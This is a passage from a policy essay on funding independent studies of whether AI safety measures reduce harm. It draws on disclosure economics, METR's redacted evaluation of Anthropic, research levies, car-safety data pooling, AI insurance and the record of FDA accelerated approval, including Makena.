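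*Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products* (Wagner, 1997) examined this behaviour among manufacturers. Wagner later wrote in the *Duke Law Journal* of an "ignorance equilibrium", in which companies generally resist documenting the harm they do. *When a Corporation's Deliberate Ignorance Causes Harm* (Wagner, 2024) explains how the law can reward them for it. People who sue over an injury need scientific research to argue that the product caused it, so a company that controls the research can hold off the lawsuits.

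A harmful crisis measure could easily go unnoticed. If it caused 400 extra injuries a year on top of 10,000, nobody could tell from medical records which injuries were the extra ones, or that there were any. Even a good study would be of limited use to an individual claimant, because civil courts usually ask whether a product more likely than not caused the harm, and the chance that the measure had caused any particular injury would be under 4%. The company might have more to fear from regulators, or from a court that learned it had kept the measure running after seeing the study's result.

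### When the law encourages testing

Requiring companies to publish their results can reduce the number of tests they run. Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, show why with a model in which companies can pay to learn how dangerous their products are. Each company makes a different product, so none can free ride on another's tests, but companies can still prefer not to know the risks.

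In a simplified example with invented numbers, a company earns $100 million if customers learn that its product is safe, $60 million if they learn that it is dangerous, and $80 million if they know that nobody has tested it. A test is equally likely to show that the product is safe or dangerous. If the law requires companies to disclose test results, a company that tests earns $80 million on average, the same as one that doesn't, so it has no reason to pay for a test.

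If disclosure is voluntary, companies publish only good results. Customers can't tell whether a silent company is hiding a bad result or just hasn't tested, so they will be somewhat suspicious of it. Suppose a silent company earns $75 million. A company that tests has an even chance of a good result, which it publishes and earns $100 million, or a bad one, which it withholds and earns $75 million. The average is $87.5 million, which is $12.5 million more than it would earn without testing, so it would pay up to $12.5 million for the test.

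In the full model, even companies that must disclose their results have some reason to test, because they can adjust their prices to what they learn. They always have more reason to test when disclosure is voluntary, so they run more tests but publish only the favourable results. Polinsky and Shavell prove that either rule can be better for society, depending on the circumstances. The trade-off would disappear if a government could perfectly control which tests companies run, because it could require disclosure without discouraging testing.

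The model's results on liability are more encouraging. Under negligence, a company pays for harm only if it took less care than the law requires. Companies in the model take the required care and never pay, so they have the same reasons to avoid testing as before. Under strict liability, a company pays for all the harm its product causes, however careful it was. Customers expect compensation, so they stop worrying about the risk and the company gains nothing by hiding it. The company also has a reason to measure the risk, because it pays for the harm.

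The model assumes, however, that courts can tell what the product caused. Wagner argues that they often can't, because the company chose not to collect the evidence they need. Strict liability would encourage the crisis study only if someone else could establish the harm and if the liability also covered injuries the company could have prevented. A company liable only for the injuries its measure caused could avoid the risk by removing the measure, without learning whether it helped. If the company had to pay in full for both kinds of injury, it would capture the whole $36 million and have reason to pay for the study by itself.

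### Results that stay inside the company

A company can also run an experiment and keep the result private. This gets around the second premise of the free-rider argument, because rivals can't use a result they haven't seen, though they might learn something from whether the company keeps the measure. But it is wasteful, because if all five companies ran the crisis study privately, they would spend $100 million on answers that one $20 million study might have given them all.

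They probably wouldn't run that study, though. With only $9 million at stake, each would look for something cheaper, such as counting how many users open the helpline link. We should therefore expect many private experiments on surrogate endpoints and few on injuries. A study that links hospital records is also hard to keep secret, since hundreds of thousands of people have to consent to it.

AI companies withhold evidence because of competition. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. It did not assess the effect of a safety measure, but it shows what an outside evaluator can publish when a company controls the data.

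Anthropic let METR interview staff and see forecasts, internal measurements from training, and scores for unreleased models. In return, Anthropic could redact anything that wasn't already public. METR could say whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended on the missing material. METR published its main conclusions freely, including that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. But Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it "could accelerate other AI developers". The report lists which important evidence METR could and couldn't discuss.

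A committee of the UK House of Commons then asked for the full version. White (2026), the company's head of UK and Ireland, refused in a letter titled *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, but accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify. The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied the same day, 4 December, that the refusal strengthens concerns that AI companies put competition ahead of public safety, and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December.

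These redactions can reasonably be defended, because details that help a rival speed up its research could make the whole field move faster, which many people consider dangerous in itself. The same reason wouldn't justify hiding the results of the crisis study, because a rival that used them would only make its own chatbot safer. A company could fairly withhold details that would help attackers get past a misuse classifier, but still publish how much harm the classifier prevented and how it measured this.

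Restricted access can still be useful. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on a private version of a report that Anthropic had published in August. METR agreed that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, wanted fewer redactions but accepts them if they were necessary to get the report at all. This resembles Polinsky and Shavell's trade-off, since a company that had to publish everything might not give evaluators access.

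In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that nobody can develop safety standards from judgements whose basis is hidden. That objection is especially strong for deployment evidence, because other companies need it to choose their own measures. A confidential copy of the evidence would let a parliamentary committee check an evaluator's conclusions, but it wouldn't help a competitor decide whether to adopt a crisis response.

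## Choosing who pays

If the five chatbot companies split the price of the crisis study equally, each would pay $4 million, or 8 cents for each of its 50 million users. The result would be worth about 67 cents per user, so the price is a minor obstacle once everyone contributes. It is harder to decide who chooses the question, who supplies the data and who hires the researchers, because anyone who controls one of these can spoil a study that others paid for.

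| Who pays | Who chooses the question | Who holds the data | How it tends to fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company, under a legal duty | The regulator, or the company if the duty is vague | The company | The company picks a study that can't embarrass it |
| The whole industry, through a levy | A public fund | The companies | The fund pays for research that needs no company data |
| Companies, through fees to a regulator | The regulator | The companies | Licensing work uses up the fees |
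| Members of a joint institute | The members | The institute | Members avoid awkward questions |
| Taxpayers, through grants | The grant-giver | Companies and hospitals | The money arrives after the launch plans are fixed |
| Insurers | The insurers | The insurers | They study only harms that lead to claims |
| A buyer who pays for results | Whoever writes the contract | Whoever measures the results | Chance or a poor measure decides the payment |

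### The company pays for its own study

A law could require each company to study its own measures. Companies already have the users and the data, and nobody would have to set up a fund. But separate studies of the same measure would be wasteful, so the law should let companies meet this requirement through joint studies.

Medical device research gives a reason to be wary of studies funded by companies that stand to benefit from the results. *Funding of evidence included within public comments* (Lu, Ji and colleagues, 2024) examined 681 comments that doctors, companies and others sent to Medicare about four coverage decisions on heart and lung devices. The comments cited 198 identifiable articles, 170 of which included funding statements or authors' disclosures. Of those 170, 56% had funding from a manufacturer that would benefit from coverage, or an author who had received money from one.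 Lu and colleagues also cite earlier research showing that industry-funded studies reach favourable conclusions more often.

This doesn't prove that the money changed the results. Manufacturers may mostly pay for trials of devices that work, and many of the trials might never have happened without their funding. But a sponsor can avoid finding harm, without falsifying anything, by running a trial that is too small. Suppose the crisis measure raised hospital treatment by 29%, the same percentage by which the outpatient skills programme raised self-harm. A trial with 148,000 people per group would almost certainly detect the increase, but one with 5,000 per group would miss it about seven times in ten. If the smaller trial missed it, the company could truthfully announce that it had found no statistically significant harm.

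### Levies on health plans, drug marketing and gambling

A compulsory levy stops free riding because no company can leave the others to pay. Since 2012, the United States has charged health plans a fee that helps fund the Patient-Centered Outcomes Research Institute (PCORI), a non-profit body that compares medical treatments. The IRS's *Patient-Centered Outcomes Research Trust Fund fee (IRC 4375, 4376, and 4377)* gives the latest rate as $3.84 a year for each person covered, up from $1 in the first year. Medicare and Medicaid are exempt, and the fee runs until 2029.

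The fund has paid for a lot of research. *Comparative Effectiveness Research* (2025), a GAO audit for the US Congress, reports that PCORI and the health department committed $3.1 billion between 2019 and 2024. By December 2024, PCORI had funded 950 studies, and 584 of them were complete. Its 271 awards for mental and behavioural health averaged about $4.7 million, roughly a quarter of what the crisis study cost.

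But PCORI's studies take five years on average to finish, review and publish, which would be too slow for most AI products. Between 2016 and March 2025, the health department publicised the results of only 16 PCORI studies and helped put one into practice, though PCORI also runs its own programme for this. PCORI was also slow to concentrate on its main task, comparing treatments. The Center for American Progress' *Re-evaluating the Patient-Centered Outcomes Research Institute* found that only 37% of PCORI's grant money went to this work in the first four years, when the think tank wanted at least 80%.

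Italy introduced a charge on drug companies of 5% of what they spend on promotion, and later added another 2%. The money funds independent research, so the companies that spend the most on promotion contribute the most to it. In *Italian program for independent research on drugs*, Traversa, Masiero and colleagues (2016) followed 62 of the studies the charge funded, all on rare diseases. Researchers had published 39 of them by late 2015, and about four in ten of those either settled a clinical question or reported a possible breakthrough. The approved projects were cheap, averaging roughly €214,000 each.

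One of these trials randomised 251 patients with severe haemophilia to clotting factor from donated plasma or to a far more expensive engineered version. Patients given the engineered version were more likely to develop antibodies that stopped the treatment working. The manufacturers of that version would have had little reason to pay for a trial that could show this.

The Italian programme was slow and politically fragile. The median study took 74 months from contract to publication. AIFA, the Italian drug agency, dropped its rare-disease calls after 2007 and had put the whole programme on hold by 2016, partly because of scepticism about independent research. The programme later resumed. *Rare disease clinical trials in Italy (2022–May 2026)* (De Paola, Galliccia and colleagues, 2026) counts 282 studies from nine calls between 2005 and 2018, and AIFA (2025) announced another €17.8 million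 for rare diseases. The AIFA budget shows that the charge must also pay for drug information and safety monitoring, so research competes with the agency's other work for money.

Britain introduced a gambling levy in April 2025. Under the previous system of voluntary contributions, the regulator required operators to give money each year to organisations working on gambling harm. The government's guidance, *Statutory gambling levy*, sets a rate of 1.1% of gross gambling yield for online operators, 0.5% for casinos and betting shops, and 0.1–0.2% for most others. The levy raised just under £120 million in its first year. About 83% came from online and other remote operators, according to a minister's answer in Parallel Parliament's *Gambling* (2025). Half the money goes to treatment, 30% to prevention and 20% to research.

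The research share gives UKRI, Britain's public research funder, £20–25 million a year for five years. By August 2026 its published awards were mainly an evidence centre, 19 partnerships and more than 30 rapid reviews of existing research. No award title describes a trial of a protection that gambling companies use, such as a deposit limit. The programme is new, so trials may follow. But money from an AI levy could easily be spent the same way in its first years, because trials, unlike reviews, need companies to cooperate. The law creating the levy should reserve money for studies that measure whether safety measures reduce harm, and require companies to supply the data.

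Replacing the voluntary system also disrupted services. SBC News (2026) reports that Gamban, which makes software that blocks gambling sites, lost its funding because the new body in charge of prevention in England wouldn't support a limited company. Gamban closed a joint programme that had offered free blocking and counselling, and began charging users in England and Scotland. Researchers also complained that the new system involved industry too closely. Times Higher Education's *Gambling research ‘at risk of going backwards’ despite new levy* describes their anger at a £10 million funding call that required partnerships with outside organisations and listed industry among the possible partners. An AI levy would face both problems, because the companies that could supply useful tools and data are the ones researchers need to be independent of.

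### Users, small firms and open-weight developers

The design of a levy affects who ends up paying it. If a company owes a fixed $4 million however many users it has, and it already charges the most profitable price, it can't recover the money by raising prices, so its shareholders will probably bear the cost. If it owes 8 cents per user, serving each user costs more, and it will try to pass some of that on. It could show more advertisements to people who use the chatbot for free, or charge subscribers more. If one user in 20 subscribes and the company recovers the whole levy from subscribers, each will pay an extra $1.60.

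The objection that users would end up paying is weak at these amounts, especially since most of the benefit goes to them and the people around them. It would be stronger against a permanent charge at the health plans' rate. At $3.84 a year for each of 250 million users, that charge would raise $960 million a year, enough for 48 crisis studies, and there probably aren't that many worth running every year.

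Equal shares would be unfair to a small firm. If a sixth company with 1 million users joined the other five, an equal share would cost it about $3.3 million, whereas a charge in proportion to users would cost it about $80,000. The fund could also exempt the smallest firms from paying. Britain waives gambling levy bills below £10, which exempts almost nobody. A much higher threshold would spare start-ups but give companies a reason to stay just under it. The fund should still be able to study exempt firms, because a small companion app, for example, might have unusually vulnerable users.

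Open-weight developers are harder to charge because they publish their models' files for anyone to run and can't tell how many people do. One download might serve a single hobbyist or a million customers. It makes more sense to charge the company that runs the model as a public service, because it has the user accounts, controls many of the safety measures and can randomise its users. This leaves out people who run a model on their own computers. Nobody holds data on them, so the realistic option is a public grant for experiments with volunteers or hired testers.

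### How the car industry pooled its data

Car safety is the best precedent for measuring a safety feature repeatedly in ordinary use. Automatic emergency braking stops or slows a car when a crash is imminent. Insurers, carmakers and the US government have helped measure how well it works.

US car insurers pay for safety research through the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS). According to IIHS's *Who we are*, three associations representing 80% of the US car insurance market founded it in 1959, and it became an independent research organisation about a decade later. Insurers still provide all its funding. Because so much of the market contributed from the start, most of the benefit presumably went to the insurers who paid. A sister institute holds claims data covering most private cars in the United States, and IIHS gives its members tools for decoding vehicle identification numbers.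 Researchers can use data like these to compare claims for cars with and without a particular feature.

NHTSA's *PARTS* describes a separate partnership between carmakers and the federal road safety regulator. The carmakers voluntarily give records of which cars have automatic braking to an independent third party, which combines them with police crash reports. MITRE's *Largest Automatic Emergency Braking Study Finds Systems Improving Over Time* (2025) covers 98 million vehicles and 21.2 million crashes. WardsAuto reports that automatic braking reduced rear-end crashes by 46% in cars from 2015–2017 and by 52% in cars from 2021–2023. A later study, PARTS's *Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury*, found up to 60% fewer rear-end crashes with injuries.

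Repeating the study for each generation of cars is a good way to deal with evidence decay. It also helped that two groups with different interests reached similar conclusions. The Taipei Times (2022) reported an earlier PARTS study that found rear-end crashes were halved, and an insurance industry study that found a reduction of more than 40% for pickup trucks.

AI companies could copy the arrangement, with hospitals in place of the police. They could also improve on it, because a chatbot company can assign its safety measure at random, whereas PARTS compares cars that happen to differ in their equipment.

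The partnership is not fully independent, however. A General Motors employee and a regulator co-chaired the group that chose the methods for PARTS's *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025), and staff from most of the other carmakers contributed. So far, the partnership has produced findings that carmakers are happy to share. A voluntary partnership of chatbot companies might break up after its first finding that a popular measure causes harm, so before anyone sees a result, members should commit to publishing the findings and providing several years of data.

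### What AI insurers know

An insurer that pays for harm caused by AI has a reason to learn which safety measures prevent it, and its claims records could supply the data. The market is still too young and patchy for this. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 55 threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions, using public information up to May 2026. Insurers advertised cover for 17% of the 1,430 combinations and excluded 6%. Another 9% were ambiguous, and for the rest, the product was irrelevant to the threat or there was too little public evidence to tell. The 17% is an upper limit, because a policy can cover less than its marketing suggests.

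Copyright claims, invented output and leaks of sensitive information are among the AI risks that insurers most widely cover. Two specialist insurers offer policies of up to $25 million and $50 million. Other insurers have been adding exclusions, including standard exclusions for generative AI that US insurers could adopt from January 2026.

None of the AI insurance products has published usable claims data. The two specialists had been selling cover for less than two years, and Munich Re, which has insured AI performance since 2018, doesn't publish its losses for that line. The breadth of cover is no substitute for claims data. Leung and colleagues cite a companion study that matched the same threats with 3,054 publicly reported incidents. Seven products covered model drift, a gradual loss of accuracy, though the study found no incidents of it. Only three covered deepfake fraud, the most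 frequent recent threat.

Better claims data would still leave out much of the harm. If the family of an injured user can't prove that a chatbot was responsible, the insurer pays nothing and gains nothing from a measure that would have prevented the injury. Insurers also need losses to be mostly independent, but a fault in one popular model could produce claims from thousands of businesses at once. No product in the survey covers that combined loss.

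Insurance looks more promising for fraud, where losses are financial and somebody usually reports them. Leung and colleagues suggest that regulators help to collect claims data. If they do, each record should include the model version and the safety measures in use at the time, so that researchers can tell which ones each claim involved.

### Public grants and late evaluators

A grant can pay for a study that no company wants. Between 2020 and 2024, the NHS AI in Health and Care Award allocated more than £100 million to AI products for British health care, and the 13 products closest to wide use each had an independent evaluation. According to NHS England, some evaluators found different accuracy figures from those the supplier had reported, which is a good reason to pay outsiders to check.

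But the programme hired the evaluators after it had chosen the products and the suppliers had made their deployment plans. Those plans sometimes limited the choice of hospitals, the time for collecting data and the chance to randomise. Only two of the 13 evaluations were planned as randomised trials. Most of the others compared results before and after a hospital adopted the product. In one case, more stroke patients had clots removed after hospitals installed an AI tool, but it was unclear from the interim report whether the tool was responsible or the treatment was becoming more common everywhere.

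Hospitals had their own priorities. Evaluators of a chest-scan tool planned to compare eight sites but recruited only two, and doctors there weren't using the tool's output, so the team had to switch to studying past scans. Disputes about who could share data delayed several other evaluations. When reviewers looked at the programme in early 2023, only four of the 13 projects had interim results.

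NHS England recommends allowing at least two years for such evaluations and favours before-and-after designs because they can allow for software updates. These designs make sense for a hospital tool that changes how a whole department works, but less so for a chatbot, where a randomised comparison can continue through updates. A public funder should therefore hire the evaluator first, and release money for the product only once the company has agreed to random assignment and data transfer.

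### The money in the draft American law

The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a 2026 discussion draft, would fund the Center for AI Standards and Innovation through both public money and fees. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*, it would authorise $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029 and let the centre charge fees to large developers and to the organisations that check them. Congress would still have to provide the $100 million a year, because an authorisation only permits spending.

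According to the summary, the centre would write voluntary guidelines and standards for AI security, evaluate AI systems, monitor progress, support tools for detecting synthetic content and license the outside checkers. None of these uses is a study of whether safety measures reduce harm. A sympathetic director might interpret "evaluate AI systems" to include collecting evidence from deployment, and the crisis study would take only a fifth of one year's $100 million. But the study would compete with work that the law names explicitly and with licence applications that have to be processed each year. If legislators want studies of whether safety measures reduce harm, they should name them in the law and set aside a share of the money, as Britain does for gambling research.

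A regulator funded by fees from a few large developers may also hesitate to upset them, and its budget will fall if one of them closes or moves abroad. Fixing the fee rate in law for several years would reduce the first risk, because companies couldn't use each year's bill to bargain.

### Paying only for results

A buyer can also make payment depend on whether a product works. Italy has done this with drugs since 2006. *Reconciling uncertainty of costs and outcomes with the need for access* describes online registries that record who receives a drug, who responds and who stops treatment. The registries covered more than 60 medicines and about 450,000 patients, and the drug agency could link them to agreements that tie reimbursement to how well a drug performs. *The Evolution of AIFA Registries to Support Managed Entry Agreements* calls the registries a key part of the contract between the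 agency and the drug company, which gives the company a direct reason to make sure data collection continues.

The idea applies well to tools that businesses buy. Munich Re already backs AI suppliers' guarantees to customers that their products will perform at a certain level. A bank could similarly base what it pays for a fraud classifier on how much less it loses on protected accounts than on a comparison group.

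It would work badly for the crisis measure. A doctor can often see whether a patient's tumour has shrunk, but nobody can identify the users who would have been in hospital without the chatbot's help. Suppose a health service paid $10,000 for each episode avoided. A working measure would earn $10 million a year, but chance would typically move the trial's estimate by about 360 episodes, and so the bill by $3.6 million. Someone would still have to pay for the trial, because without a comparison group the health service might reward a company simply for losing its most distressed users.

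### Letting the funder choose the evaluator

Under the draft American law, a large developer would have to hire a licensed organisation to check its safety framework. The government could revoke the licence for a serious lack of independence, and the checker would report to the government centre as well as working for the developer. These rules are useful protections against a corrupt checker, but they do less to stop a developer from choosing the most lenient of several honest checkers, or a checker from softening its report in the hope of being hired again.

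The company should pay for the evaluation but not choose the evaluator. It could pay into an account, and the regulator could then assign an evaluator from a qualified list. The company should still comment on the design, because it knows how the product works and the NHS evaluators ran into trouble when plans didn't fit the sites. But an outside panel should approve the final protocol, as the NHS programme's advisory group did. The evaluator should also have the right to publish, as eSafety's academic partners do in Australia.

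Public funders need the same restraint. A ministry that has promoted an age limit for years may want a favorable result as much as a company with a new product does, and it can also choose sympathetic researchers or an outcome measure likely to favor its policy. An arm's-length research council would be a better choice to commission a study of the age limit.

The best route depends largely on who can use the answer and who already holds the outcome data.

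| Safety measure | Suggested funding | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Crisis response in a chatbot | Levy in proportion to users, with an independent body linking hospital records | Every provider can use the answer, and none gains enough to pay alone |
| Age check required by law | Public grant through an arm's-length research council | The government needs the answer for its own decision |
| Fraud classifier or account bans | Joint institute of AI companies, banks and insurers | Banks and insurers bear losses and have records of them |
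| Classifier against mass-casualty weapons | Fees from large developers, with the regulator choosing the testers | Few companies need it, and the details may be too dangerous to publish |
| Secret safeguard in one company's product | The company pays and the regulator assigns the evaluator | Rivals can't copy the safeguard, so they gain little from the study |
| Safety tool sold to businesses | Payment that depends on results | There is a separate buyer, who can often measure its own losses |
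| Safeguard built into an open-weight model | Public grant for controlled experiments, or a levy on companies hosting the model | The developer may have neither user data nor revenue |

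## Conditional approval of medicines and its record

A company with the money and a legal duty to run a study may still complete it late or never. The best evidence on how often this happens comes from accelerated approval, the American form of conditional approval, which began in 1992.

### How accelerated approval works

The kidney drug followed the usual steps. A company shows that a drug affects a surrogate endpoint, the FDA approves it, and a confirmatory study then leads to full approval or withdrawal. The pathway is only for drugs that treat serious conditions and offer something existing treatments don't. A company can also use an intermediate endpoint, such as how long a pregnancy lasts, instead of a surrogate. The FDA asks for evidence of the drug's effect on the endpoint that is as strong as for any other approval, but it is less certain that the effect helps patients.

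The company and the FDA agree on a deadline for the confirmatory trial. The law allows but does not require the FDA to withdraw the approval if the trial fails or the company doesn't pursue it diligently. A company that objects can contest the withdrawal before the drug comes off the market.

The FDA's accelerated approval pathway began with HIV drugs. According to *Analysis of FDA's Accelerated Approval Program Performance December 1992–December 2021*, 65% of approvals in the pathway's first ten years were for infectious diseases, while 83% in the most recent decade analyzed were for cancer.

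The European Union's version, conditional marketing authorisation, is similar but expires after one year. The company must apply each year to renew it and report on the studies it still has to complete. An American accelerated approval has no expiry date, so a drug with an overdue trial stays on sale until the company withdraws it or the FDA acts. The EU can also accept early evidence that is incomplete in other ways, for example because a trial was small.

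### How many trials are late

*Timing of Confirmatory Trials for Drugs Granted Accelerated Approval* (Deshmukh, Kesselheim and Rome, 2023) examined whether companies met the FDA's deadlines for confirmatory trials. For approvals from January 2012 to July 2021, the FDA required 177 trials covering 140 uses of drugs. The median deadline was 3.5 years after approval. By September 2021, 100 of the trials had either finished or come due, and 54 of those were late. Among cancer trials, 39 of 84 were late, compared with 15 of 16 for other diseases.

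The same 100 trials can produce very different headlines, depending on the question.

| Question about the 100 trials | Answer |
|---|---|
| How many did companies settle by the deadline? | 46 |
| How many had they settled by September 2021, on time or late? | 76 |
| How many were overdue and still open in September 2021? | 24 |

"Settled" here also covers requirements that the FDA dropped and three uses that manufacturers withdrew after the deadline. The late trials that companies settled were typically a year late, and the 24 still open were already overdue by a median of 1.8 years.

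The US health department's Inspector General (HHS OIG) asked a question closer to the last one in the table. Its *Delays in Confirmatory Trials for Drug Applications Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* counted 278 applications approved since 1992. In May 2022, 104 of them still had unfinished trials, and 35 of those had a trial past its original completion date, which is 34% of the unfinished group but 13% of all the approvals. Four applications had trials between five and nearly 12 years late. According to RAPS's *OIG raises concerns about accelerated approval*, companies had completed the trials for 139 of the other applications, taking 48 months on average, and 35 approvals had ended in withdrawal. The count of overdue trials leaves out every trial that finished late, so it will always look better than Deshmukh and colleagues' figure.

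More recent data look better still. Dardouri and DiStefano, in *The Scale of Prolonged Uncertainty*, found 24 overdue requirements in January 2026. The median delay was about 4.6 months, though seven were more than a year late, including one that was nearly five years late. They also estimated how many Americans qualified for each drug, from about 334 people with a rare sarcoma to roughly 35,000 with one type of lung cancer. These estimates count everyone who could have received the drug, many of whom probably never took it.

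The FDA's latest status report covers every kind of post-marketing requirement, including safety studies and studies in children. *FDA finds most postmarketing requirements, commitments progressing on schedule* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that 70% of 1,636 open requirements were on schedule. But of the 316 requirements that the FDA set in fiscal year 2018, companies had fulfilled only 112 by the end of fiscal year 2024, and another 75 were delayed. The article also reports that the FDA never received 101 of the 750 annual progress reports due that year. The FDA's *Report on the Performance of Drug and Biologics Firms* (2026) describes the position on 30 September 2024, so its information was about 18 months old when it was published in April 2026.

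### A study with a happier answer

In July 2026, Siebert and colleagues published a study in *JAMA Network Open* that seems to contradict this record. They examined 370 drugs that the FDA approved between 2016 and 2023, as Al-Faruque (2026) reports in *Study*. Companies owed 88 safety or efficacy trials for 59 of these drugs, and had completed 76 (86%) by the end of 2023. The 86% is a share of trials, although news coverage reported it as "nearly nine out of ten drugs".

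The result is compatible with the others, partly because the study looked at a different set of trials. It pooled confirmatory trials with safety trials and trials in children, and it covered only a small part of companies' post-marketing obligations. The FDA has set about 300 post-marketing requirements a year since 2018, which would come to more than 2,000 over the study's eight years. Many of those will have been laboratory work, analyses of existing data or requirements for older drugs. *Postmarketing commitments for novel drugs and biologics* found that only 33 of the 331 voluntary commitments companies made for drugs approved between 2009 and 2012 were for new clinical trials. Still, the sample of 88 is small, and its completion rate is surprisingly high given that it includes drugs approved in 2023. Perhaps many of the trials were short or already running when the FDA approved the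 drug.

Siebert and colleagues also counted trials that companies finished, whether or not they met the deadline. Counting this way alone raises the figure in Deshmukh and colleagues' data from 46% to 76%.

A finished trial may also fail to settle what patients want to know. *Spending by the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services* examined 38 drugs with accelerated approval and found that for 23 of them, every confirmatory trial used another surrogate endpoint. A drug that won approval by shrinking tumours could then win full approval by delaying their growth, without anyone learning whether patients live longer. A confirmatory trial with a surrogate endpoint can still be useful, for example if it is larger than the first trial or has a better comparison group. Other requirements end without an answer because the FDA releases a company from a study that is no longer feasible or would no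 longer be useful, as *Premarket Pivotal Trial End Points and Postmarketing Requirements for FDA Breakthrough Therapies* explains.

Trial results also need to reach people. In Siebert and colleagues' sample, companies had completed 76 of the 88 trials they were required to run (86%) and published 67. The published trials are 76% of those required, which is respectable but ten points below the completion rate.

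### Makena, 2011 to 2023

Makena was a weekly hormone injection for pregnant women who had previously given birth prematurely. Premature babies are more likely to die or become seriously ill, and the FDA had approved no other drug to prevent premature birth.

The evidence for Makena came from a trial of 463 women at 19 American university hospitals between 1999 and 2002. Among women on the drug, 37% gave birth before 37 weeks, compared with 55% on placebo. The FDA's *Briefing Materials Supporting CDER's Proposal to Withdraw Approval of Makena* (2022) calls the placebo rate exceptionally high. The researchers had planned for a fall from 37% to 25%, so the rate among women on the drug was about what they had expected on placebo.

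The trial was not designed to test whether the babies were healthier. In 2006, the FDA's outside advisers voted 16 to 5 that preventing births before 37 weeks was not an adequate surrogate for better infant health. The agency changed its position after new research showed that babies born only a few weeks early also do worse, and it approved Makena in February 2011, on the third attempt.

By then the confirmatory trial, which needed 1,700 women, had been running since 2009. The FDA expected American recruitment to become difficult once doctors could prescribe the drug, and it did. Of the 1,708 women who enrolled, only 391 were from the United States, most of whom had joined before the approval, and 61% were from Russia and Ukraine. The last participant's final visit was in October 2018, almost nine years after the trial started. The two required studies were originally due in 2016 and 2018,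 and each got a two-year extension (Brennan, 2019, *Makena Withdrawal?*).

| Outcome | First trial, drug and placebo | Confirmatory trial, drug and placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Birth before 37 weeks | 37% and 55% | 23% and 22% |
| Birth before 35 weeks | 21% and 31% | 11% and 12% |
| Baby died or had a serious complication | 12% and 17% | 5.4% and 5.2% |

The confirmatory trial found neither an improvement in the babies' health nor the effect that had earned the drug its approval. Its results were compatible with anything from 3.0 percentage points fewer births before 37 weeks to 5.4 points more, far from the 18-point reduction in the first trial. The trial was less decisive about the babies' health, because it did not rule out a benefit of up to two points.

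AMAG, which owned Makena at the time, announced the failure in March 2019. That October, the FDA's advisers voted only 9 to 7 for withdrawal, and five of the six who practised obstetrics wanted the drug to stay on the market. The FDA formally proposed withdrawal in October 2020, and the company asked for a hearing. According to *Presiding Officer's Written Report Summarizing Public Hearing* (Witten, 2023), the agency took ten months to grant the hearing and another 14 to hold it, with disputes over documents in between.

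Covis, which had bought AMAG, argued that the results differed because the second trial had enrolled women at lower risk. It wanted to keep selling Makena to high-risk women while it ran another trial. But its evidence that the drug helped them included an analysis of just 87 of the second trial's 1,708 women, selected after the results were in and judged by a new outcome measure. Anyone who searches enough subgroups will find one that looks good by chance, and the FDA found no subgroup that benefited in both trials. Covis also warned that if Makena were withdrawn, women would turn to versions mixed by pharmacies, and Black women, who have more premature births, would lose their only option. One adviser, Ellenberg, answered that "Nobody needs a drug that doesn't work", though she accepted that the trials hadn't proved Makena useless either.

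The advisers voted 14 to 1 against leaving Makena on the market during a new trial. In March 2023, Covis offered to withdraw the drug but wanted time to use up its stock and let current patients finish their courses. Craven (2023), in *FDA withdraws pre-term birth drug Makena*, reports that the FDA refused and withdrew its approval in April. By then Makena had been on the market for 12 years, four of them after its maker announced that the trial had failed, and had brought in more than $1.5 billion, according to BioCentury's *Makena shows why FDA wants confirmatory trials started before accelerated approval* (2023).

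### A device study that lost its patients

The FDA can also require studies as a condition of approving medical devices. In 2006, it allowed Allergan and Mentor to sell silicone breast implants on condition that each followed about 40,000 women for ten years. Only studies of that size could detect rare illnesses that the implants might cause.

Enrolment went well because surgeons could sign women up when they received their implants, but follow-up went poorly. In 2011, the FDA reported that Mentor had three-year data from only 21% of its participants, or about 8,400 of 40,000 women. A disease that affected one woman in 5,000 would produce about eight cases in the full group, but fewer than two among those who replied.

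The missing women also made the remaining data hard to trust. If women who fell ill were twice as likely as the others to return the questionnaire, the disease would look about twice as common as it was, and if they were half as likely, it would look about half as common. The study enrolled enough women to answer the question, but its sponsor had too little reason to follow up with them and they had little reason to reply. In 2019, the FDA sent Mentor a warning letter because its study of a later implant had enrolled too few patients and again followed up too few.

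### Why the trials come late

Any product that patients can get without joining a trial has Makena's recruitment problem. The patient representative at the hearing said what she would do if offered a place in a trial while Makena was on sale: "I would find a way to get it." *Prevention of Preterm Birth with Progesterone* adds that the women who enrolled differed in their risks from those in the first trial. The recruitment problem therefore also gave the company its main argument for dismissing the result.

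A company can also earn more by delaying its trial. Makena's sales averaged $324 million a year from 2015 to 2017. Suppose a drug sells $300 million a year and has a 40% chance of failing its trial. Finishing the trial a year earlier would cost the company an expected $120 million in sales (0.4 × $300 million). To offset this, a good result would have to add $200 million in sales in the year gained (0.6 × $200 million = $120 million). A good result might increase sales somewhat, because doctors and insurers may trust the drug more, but patients can already buy it.

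The public pays much of the cost of drugs whose trials are overdue. The Inspector General estimated that Medicare and Medicaid, the two main public insurance programmes, spent more than $18 billion on 18 such drugs between 2018 and 2021. That is about $250 million a year for each drug, though some of the spending may have come before the trial deadlines passed.

This evidence does not prove that companies delay trials on purpose. Deshmukh and colleagues could not identify the reasons for the delays they counted. Medical Economics' *FDA accelerates drug approvals but then some follow up trials lag* reports two common problems from the Inspector General's review: the standard treatment may change during a trial, which can make the comparison group out of date, and drugs change owners. Makena had five owners in 12 years, and each new one took over a trial it hadn't planned.

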